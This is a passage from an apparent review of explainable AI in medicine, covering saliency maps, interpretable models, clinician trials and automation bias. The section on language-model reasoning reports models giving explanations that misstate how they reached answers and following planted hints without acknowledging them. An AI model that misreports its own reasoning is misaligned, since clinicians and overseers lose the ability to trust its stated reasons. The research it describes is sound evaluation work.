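heat in a cell = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

If two patterns have weights of 2 and −1, a cell with strengths of 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. A cell with strengths of 0 and 4 would get −4, which the method sets to zero. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it. Each cell covers a hundredth of the image, so the smooth result looks more precise than it is.

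In networks of this design, before negative values are set to zero, the map's cell values add up to the score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it does not independently check whether the score is right.

### Showing similar cases

Some tools show past cases that resemble the current one. A neural network turns each stored image into a list of numbers that summarises its patterns. The software does the same for the new image, finds the stored images with the closest lists, and displays them with their confirmed diagnoses. A dermatologist might see that seven of the ten most similar moles were malignant.

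Similar past cases explain a tool's output only if the tool uses them to make its prediction. If it reports a 70% chance of malignancy because seven of the ten most similar cases were malignant, those cases explain the score. If another part of the network produces the score, the cases show only what the network treats as similar, and the score could be 30% or 90% with the same ten cases. Neither design shows the doctor why the tool treats two images as similar. Two moles may match because of their borders, or because both photographs include a ruler. The method still gives the doctor some facts as well as an estimate, because the past patients' diagnoses are known.

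### Testing heat maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain, 2018) was an early test of whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps, which should change greatly if they explain what the network learned. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and a combination of the two methods failed. The maps from the failed methods barely changed when the weights were random and looked much like the output of a simple program that traces edges, yet they still seemed sensible to a person looking at them.

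Passing this test shows only that the map depends on the model. A stricter test removes the parts of the image that the map highlights and measures how far the model's score falls. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), in its account of later work, explains that blacking out a patch can distort the score if the network's training images had no such patches. Newer versions of the test fill the gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels.

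Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, applied Grad-CAM, a newer version of the saliency map, to networks that classify lesions on mammograms as malignant or benign. In at least 94% of images, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the network's score more than removing the least highlighted ones, so the maps were at least partly faithful. Yet the most highlighted point fell on or near the cancer in only 58% of images of fatty breasts and 44% of images of dense ones, where tumours are harder to see. Differences in lesion type, chiefly more calcium deposits in the dense breasts, accounted for about half of that gap.

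The networks also relied less on the lesion itself in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed the cancer may have accurately shown that the network was using something else. Such a miss would be a useful warning to a radiologist only if it usually meant that the score was wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on two networks trained at one American hospital and then run on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the random-weights test. With the better network, the hottest point on its heat map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings on the Stanford images. Other radiologists hit that area 88.8% of the time. Accuracy varied greatly by condition. The heat map correctly located enlarged hearts 96% of the time at the original hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time in Hanoi.

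Chapagai and colleagues scored each heat map by how strongly its heat was concentrated on the chest. About half or more of the networks' positive findings were false, but incorrect findings usually came with maps as plausible as those for correct ones. For the better network in Hanoi, 56.6% of positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence scores cut that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting findings by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

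This comparison is the best evidence here that doctors can't use a heat map to decide which outputs to reject, but its scoring was crude. A map centred on the wrong lung would have scored well, and a radiologist might notice that mistake. No radiologists took part, so experiments with clinicians are needed to show whether heat maps help radiologists catch errors.

### When two methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same output of the same model. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) called this the disagreement problem in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* and showed an example to 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians. In the example, a tool had correctly predicted that a patient would get worse. The top reason from one method was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but none of the three reasons from the other method matched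 it. The clinicians were not very troubled by the disagreement as long as the alert was right.

Heat maps produced by different methods also disagree. Chapagai and colleagues compared maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME. LIME blanks out random patches of the image, reruns the model about a thousand times, and fits a simple formula to the results. For the better network, Grad-CAM and SHAP broadly agreed about how concentrated each map was on the chest, but LIME agreed only weakly with either.

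Explanation methods can disagree even when none has a bug. The TREWS sepsis alert, for example, identifies the most important measurements by replacing each in turn with an average value. If replacing a value is treated as forgetting it, this method gives lactate 40 − 14 = 26 points in the worked example and age 40 − 30 = 10. The total of 36 exceeds the whole rise because the method counts the 6 shared points twice.

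Explanation methods differ more when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose the predicted risk is 10% without creatinine or urea, and 40% with either or both. SHAP attributes 15 percentage points to each. Replacing one input at a time attributes nothing to either, because the other still supplies the information. Both results are correct, but SHAP divides the rise in risk between the inputs, while replacement shows what would happen if one measurement were missing. A nurse who sees a list of "main factors" on a screen can't tell which of these it shows.

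### Reasons written by a language model

Language models write their reasons a word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the text before it. Researchers call reasons written before the answer a chain of thought. These reasons can influence the answer because the model processes them before writing it. But much of the computation happens inside the network and doesn't have to appear in the text.

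A model can give an inaccurate explanation of how it reached an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with remembered sums, but when users asked how it had added the numbers, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The paper also reports that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought relied on them as an account of how the model works.

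Researchers mostly test a model's explanations of its medical answers by deleting something the model cited and checking whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to quote the phrase in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. Blanking out one of these phrases changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and found that 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

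In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It correctly answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the jaw and palate from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. They concluded that the model had cited the facial features in its explanation without using them to reach its answer.

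That conclusion is too strong, because the low percentages can't show how many of the stated reasons were false. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing a real reason may not change the answer. A doctor who cites five findings would often reach the same diagnosis from four. This may also explain why, in the same study, cited concepts mattered more often behind wrong answers (39.8%) than behind right ones (21.2%). The questions answered correctly may have been easier ones with many clues, where removing one rarely matters.

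Planted hints provide better evidence of whether explanations are accurate. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half, although the hint had clearly driven the answers. A mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter might have a similar effect, but the study tested only blunt hints in exam questions.

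*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 models with downloadable weights acknowledged using hints when they answered general and scientific questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a doctor who reads only the final answer would miss most of them.

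The most favourable evidence comes from a test of whether reasons help to predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, make predictions from short descriptions and explain them. Some of the descriptions were of patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or breast cancer. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure was

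gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors' accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanations have removed a third of the errors. The measured reductions in errors ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides. But about 6% to 15% of them misled every predictor.

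These results are compatible with the hint tests, because an explanation can usually point to the right factors and still omit an embarrassing or unusual one. Faithfulness also seems to depend on the model and the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, though Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend with size among commercial models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't solve the problem without it, so hard diagnoses may come with more faithful reasoning than easy ones. Researchers have not yet tested this properly on long patient records, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations.

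### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

An interpretable model needs no second method to explain it, because a person can read the model itself. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known medical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

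Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, but only because hospitals knew that pneumonia is dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care, where they were treated so well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that they could not see.

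Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

Each curve can be plotted on a graph. The asthma graph showed the same misleading drop in risk, and a doctor could delete that term or redraw its graph. The graphs also showed apparently lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

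SHAP might also have exposed the asthma problem in the neural network, since it would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk for many patients. The advantage of the readable model is that its graphs are the whole model, so they show every pattern it uses. But to spot the error, a reader still has to know that asthma ought to raise the risk, and would miss a false pattern that sounds reasonable.

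### What readable models cost in accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the opaque version. Users can't tell which explanations are wrong. Rudin also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, many different models usually fit the data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

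The pneumonia data support this. The readable model had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque models built from many decision trees. A review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) covered 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical predictions. On average, machine learning had no advantage in the comparisons at low risk of bias and did better only in those at higher risk.

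The tree-based version of Epic's sepsis model clearly outperformed the logistic regression version, but Epic also tuned the newer version to local patients, so the comparison doesn't show how well a well-made readable model could have performed. Readable models also take skilled work to build, and one with a hundred curves is hard to read in practice.

Images are the hardest case for Rudin's argument, because no doctor can interpret a formula that assigns weights to pixels. Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of stored examples and calculate the score from those similarities. The examples shown to the doctor therefore determine the output, unlike those found by ordinary retrieval of similar cases. The network still learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist can see which stored tumour a shadow was matched to, but not always which features made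 them similar.

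## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians say they want explanations, and a good one could show them whether a tool's advice about a particular patient is wrong, which the tool's average accuracy can't. In experiments comparing explained with unexplained advice, explanations have mostly improved clinicians' accuracy slightly or not at all. They often make clinicians more willing to follow the advice, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject the tool's mistakes.

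### What clinicians say

All 57 acute-care clinicians surveyed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* rated transparency as important or very important. Of these clinicians, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The researchers interpret the gap between those figures as a sign that trust depends on transparency. That doesn't follow, because a clinician can value explanations and doubt a tool's reliability for unrelated reasons.

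Clinicians who want an explanation may also be looking for evidence for the recommended treatment, rather than an account of how the model works. In follow-up interviews, 11 clinicians compared mock alerts that recommended one intravenous fluid over another. Seven preferred a version with a fuller rationale and a link to the study behind the recommendation. The study gives a doctor reason to believe that the treatment works, but it doesn't explain why the model picked a particular patient.

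Rahman and colleagues interviewed 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians and concluded that explanations matter most while people are getting to know a tool, and less once it has proved accurate. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that experienced TREWS users at Johns Hopkins rarely looked at the starred measurements. But Rahman and colleagues interviewed each clinician only once, about a prototype, and none of the clinicians reported using an AI-driven tool at work, so they were predicting how their needs would change.

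The same study also suggests that senior clinicians need explanations less than junior ones, but only two participants raised this. Eleven said trust grows with repeated use and accurate predictions, and six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

Preferences between types of explanation are clearer. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same prediction, a patient's risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred a chart of SHAP values. Some valued a counterfactual explanation, which describes what changes in the measurements would change the prediction, because it seemed to suggest what to do, though it may not, since a prediction doesn't show what causes the risk. Participants found the third type, a short rule sufficient to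 produce the prediction, too superficial. Haas and colleagues recommend a quick overview with optional detail. Participants were interviewed and didn't have to make decisions that could turn out right or wrong, so the study can't show which explanation leads to better care.

### Explanations of image readings

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an early test of whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients in written cases with the help of AI models, some deliberately biased, with or without heat maps as explanations. A faithful heat map could expose the bias and give the doctor a reason to reject the output. Jackson and colleagues list the experiment among those in which wrong advice made clinicians perform worse and explanations had no effect on their performance.

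The type of explanation may matter more than its presence. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment on chest X-rays by Prinster and colleagues. Radiologists who saw which features of the image had influenced the output were more accurate, and more receptive to the advice, than those who saw typical examples of the diagnosis. The radiologists were mostly unaware that the type of explanation had affected them. This comparison can't show that either explanation is better than none.

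Two experiments that compared advice with and without explanations found that explanations helped. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy was 79.1% with unexplained advice and 83.8% with explained advice. Balanced accuracy is the average of thePERCENTAGE of diseased images correctly identified and the percentage of healthy images correctly cleared. Both groups identified 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms.

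Haas and colleagues, apparently describing the same experiment, add that radiologists with heat maps overruled wrong outputs less often. If it is the same experiment, the explanations improved the average result but made the tool's errors more likely to go uncorrected. A hospital might accept that trade-off for a tool that is usually right, but people who call for explanations expect them to guard against such errors.

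The other experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose skin lesions with plain AI advice and with explained advice. Their average balanced accuracy was 79.9% with plain advice and 82.7% with explanations. Of the 76, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

Explanations may help doctors find errors when they point to something the doctor can check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes interviews with radiologists who used several types of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type let them check individual lesions. Their confidence rose when the explanation matched the scan and fell when it exposed a mistake, but it didn't help them assess how the tool had reached the overall stage. They most trusted another type, which resembled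 clinical reasoning but took more effort to absorb.

### More reliance, more confidence

Some studies measure whether an explanation persuades clinicians to accept a tool's advice, but not whether they were right to accept it. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients facing surgery, before and after seeing a tool's advice. The advice came alone, with SHAP values, or with an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted it most readily when it came with the clinical explanation.

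Doctors may like charts of SHAP values without finding them convincing, which is useful for designers to know. But patients benefit when doctors rely more on a tool only if its advice is right. Doctors might accept a bad recommendation as readily as a good one if it comes with a fluent clinical explanation, and a study that measures only acceptance can't detect that.

Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that shows how a patient's risk has changed and which measurements influenced it, along with a recommendation written by a language model. The sixteen kidney specialists and obstetricians who used it to assess patients reported more confidence and less mental effort, but their accuracy was about the same as at baseline. Senior clinicians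 more actively looked for flaws in the system's reasons, while junior ones used the display to organise their own analysis.

The study by Kraft and colleagues is unusual because it measured accuracy on real professional work. Eight sleep specialists marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in overnight recordings of patients' brain activity and other signals. They worked sometimes by hand, sometimes with unexplained AI help, and sometimes with transparent AI help that showed the model's confidence and which signals had influenced each detection. They received the help either from the start or only after making their own marks, as a check.

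Transparent help worked best as a later check, with a median score for correctly marked events about 30% higher than with unexplained help. But checking took longer, and most of the specialists preferred having help from the start. There were eight participants, so one or two unusual people could affect the result considerably. The transparent version also combined explanations with confidence figures, so it's unclear which helped.

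The sleep study's finding that AI-assisted specialists outperformed unaided ones also depends on how their marks were judged, which was by the same clinical labelling standard used to train the model. Anyone who follows a model will tend to agree with the people who labelled its training data, whether or not those people were right.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Language models can explain their advice in the words a colleague might use. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to each diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group had no AI help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses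 with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often (interval 0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw the standard answer. Those who saw the ranked list did no better than those who saw the standard answer, although the list contained slightly more text than the step-by-step version.

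In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 did not make radiologists better at rejecting its mistakes. When its diagnosis was wrong, they followed it in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 25.0% or 30.6% with the standard answer, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. The reasoning may have made them somewhat more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which they followed in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for the standard answer. These figures give little support to the researchers' view that the reasoning worked by helping radiologists judge whether the advice was right.

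The advice also differed in accuracy, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the number of cases it got right from 15 to 16 out of 20. One extra correct case could add up to 5 points to a radiologist's score, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage. Among only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the difference was no longer significant.

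That smaller comparison isn't decisive, because it leaves out many of the harder cases and has less power to detect an effect. The step-by-step version still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a hospital should ask a language model to show its reasoning, since this improves the advice, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improves a doctor's judgement.

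The ranked list had a clearer drawback, because radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4's top choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility.

### Skin disease: doctors and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of explanation types. *Nature Medicine* published a version of this preprint under a different title in August 2026. The preprint's figures for lay people match those in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article by the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI. The figures for physicians below are from the preprint.

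The experiment had two parts. In one, 623 lay people each decided whether 12 moles were melanoma or harmless. In the other, 153 primary care physicians each looked at 12 images of skin disease and named up to three possible diagnoses, a much harder task. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of help:

- the model's prediction with a confidence figure
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map
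- the prediction with similar images that had the same diagnosis
- the prediction with written reasons

One model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, then wrote the reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The reasons therefore could not describe how the diagnosing model had worked. The experiment tests how people respond to a plausible argument, and a faithful explanation might affect them differently.

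The written reasons produced both the largest gains and the largest losses in lay people's accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points after these people saw the advice.

| Kind of help | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

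The overall result depends on how often the tool is right. If *p* is the share of images on which it gives correct advice, then

average change = *p* × (gain when right) − (1 − *p*) × (loss when wrong)

The researchers chose the images so that the tool was right on 10 of every 12. With written reasons, the net gain is therefore (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1), or about 7.7 points. Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons add 4.8 points when the advice is right and subtract 6.5 when it is wrong. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate tool, the advantage of written reasons would disappear once the tool was right less than about 58% of the time. An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice can therefore appear helpful or harmful depending on how often the tool is right in the experiment.

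Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations they read. Three dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation. When the advice was right, lay people gained more from low-quality written explanations than from low-quality heat maps or similar images. In one case the model called a harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported this by describing the mole's asymmetry. The mole was irregular, so a reader without medical training had no obvious reason to object.

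### What the physicians' results show

Without assistance, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 11.5% of the images. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw written reasons for it. The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.268). The 95% interval for the effect of adding reasons ran from a 20.7-point loss to a 4.4-point gain.

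Several press accounts left this out. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) says that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) repeats the claim. The group that saw only the prediction had the highest average, but with about 38 physicians for each kind of help, chance could easily have produced the difference. The result also doesn't show that written reasons are harmless, because the interval also includes a large loss.

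Written reasons did seem to help physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. This could matter in practice even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor whose confidence is a good guide to accuracy knows better when to order a biopsy or call a specialist. But the main test compares written reasons with no AI, so it doesn't establish that they are better than the AI's prediction alone.

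Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians, unlike lay people, resisted wrong advice. Wrong advice changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points, whatever kind of help they had. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears, because the physicians' accuracy was already so low. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the tool's wrong diagnosis would show no loss of accuracy. Lay people were right about 70% of the time before they saw the advice, so switching to a wrong answer was likely to lower their score.

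To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were never correct when the tool was wrong. More students than physicians met this definition. But a student who ignores the tool and doesn't recognise a rare rash can also be classed as deferential. The measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge, so it is unsurprising that participants classed as deferential were less accurate before seeing any advice.

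It is still reasonable to think that expertise protects doctors from wrong advice, though the skin experiment can't show how strongly. Someone who knows what Lyme disease looks like can compare a written argument with that knowledge, while a lay person may have only the argument. Jackson and colleagues found two other studies in which experts followed wrong advice less often than non-experts.

### Advice first or second

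The same experiment varied when people saw the advice. Some participants answered before seeing it, while others saw it first, answered, and then answered again with it hidden. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy, which differed by about 2 points among physicians and half a point among lay people.

Seeing the advice first seemed to increase deference. Among lay people, the share classed as deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, when the advice came with written reasons. Columbia DBMI presents seeing the advice first as physicians' weak point, and Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. However, the physicians' figure relies on the same flawed measure of deference and on groups of only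 about 19 people.

By contrast, other research supports giving advice early. Jackson and colleagues describe one study in which clinicians performed better when the advice came before their own assessment. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely helped, because doctors had already settled on an idea. The conflicting findings are compatible if early advice has more influence. It would then help when the tool is better than the doctor and do harm when the tool is wrong, much as persuasive explanations do.

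Asking doctors to answer first also takes time. In the sleep study, transparent help improved accuracy most when specialists received it after making their own marks, but most of the specialists preferred the quicker arrangement. A hospital that wants an independent first opinion would probably have to require it.

### Why the findings conflict

The experiments' results differ less than you would expect from their headlines. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate clinicians were with explained advice than with unexplained advice. The interval for the dermatologists is calculated from the published P value.

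| Experiment | Explanation | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | heat map | +4.7 | 1.1 to 8.3 |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | dermatological features | +2.8 | 0.6 to 5.0 |
| Spitzer and colleagues | step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | written reasons | −8.1 | −20.7 to 4.4 |

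A true gain of about 1 to 4 points would be consistent with all four intervals. The effect need not be the same in every study, since the tasks and explanations were so different. But the one negative result is too uncertain to contradict the positive ones, and the largest positive result is partly due to better advice.

Jackson and colleagues' review found similarly mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found a decline. This count treats every null result alike, although a small study may miss a benefit of a few points. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 decision-makers, so it would have excluded the sleep specialists and the clinicians in Zhu and colleagues' study.

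Part of the conflict probably comes from how often the tool was wrong. In three of the reviewed studies, explanations lowered performance more when the advice was incorrect, because they convinced people to accept it. In two studies, one of them among those three, explanations improved performance by increasing acceptance of correct advice. Twelve of the review's 45 studies used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers wrote or selected. In such studies, the researchers also decide how much bad advice clinicians receive, which can determine whether a persuasive explanation appears to help.

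Most of the evidence also comes from artificial conditions, since only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. The physicians in the skin experiment had a photograph but no medical history and no patient to examine, so they couldn't make the checks that staff relied on when using sepsis alerts. An explanation might matter less when a doctor can examine the patient, or it might help the doctor decide what to examine. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that only about 20% of evaluations of explanation methods involve users, and about 5% involve people doing their real work.

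Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. One of the seven asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations increased their trust. Another measured the confidence of 13 radiologists as a proxy for trust. Neither approach can show whether the physicians trusted the tool when they should have.

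Explanations can increase clinicians' trust in a tool without improving their diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the tool than plain AI advice did. Xu and colleagues cite the same experiment as one in which explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Lower trust can be better, as when explanations reduced clinicians' trust in incorrect advice in two studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

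Only 5 of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review measured clinicians' attitudes, their use of the advice and their performance together. Without all three measures, a researcher who finds no improvement can't tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Only one study followed clinicians over time, and none gave them feedback on how well they were using the tool. Researchers have therefore barely tested whether clinicians stop needing explanations as they gain experience with a tool.

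## When do clinicians follow wrong advice or ignore good advice?

Clinicians sometimes follow a machine's wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes give its good advice too little weight, which they call automation neglect. Often the same clinicians make both mistakes. As in the 100-case example, clinicians who are more willing to follow a tool in general neglect less good advice but follow more wrong advice, so a remedy needs testing on both good and bad advice.

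### Planted errors in scans

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

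In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, with and without AI. The table compares the two studies. For the brain scans, it includes only those on which the software raised a false alarm.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, with false alarm |
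|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience offered some protection in both studies. The very experienced readers of brain scans look immune, but that row rests on only 30 readings.

The mammogram figures overstate the harm done by wrong advice. Every reader saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the drop from 82.3% to 45.5% includes any help from correct suggestions. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of any tool in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment shows that wrong advice can lead even very experienced radiologists to misrate mammograms they would otherwise have rated correctly, but not how often this happens in a screening clinic.

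Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many software errors, so this result too is more a warning than an estimate of the effect in ordinary practice.

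### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Ihsan Qazi's team in Pakistan ran a similar test with a language model in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the study, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were given the original recommendations, and the other half were given a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which version each physician had been given.

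Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The course didn't fully protect them from the errors, but it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without the chatbot, so it is unknown whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

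Later work also suggests over-reliance, but it does not repeat that comparison. The team's 2026 trial used a newer model, but every participant saw planted errors because it was testing a remedy. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of over-reliance among physicians who received suggestions during a simulated consultation.

The main evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in real care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, which compared clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as compelling evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. This suggests that physicians did not copy wholesale, but the comparison would not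 detect a physician who accepted an occasional error or copied advice that matched what they would have written anyway.

### Better software, no better readings

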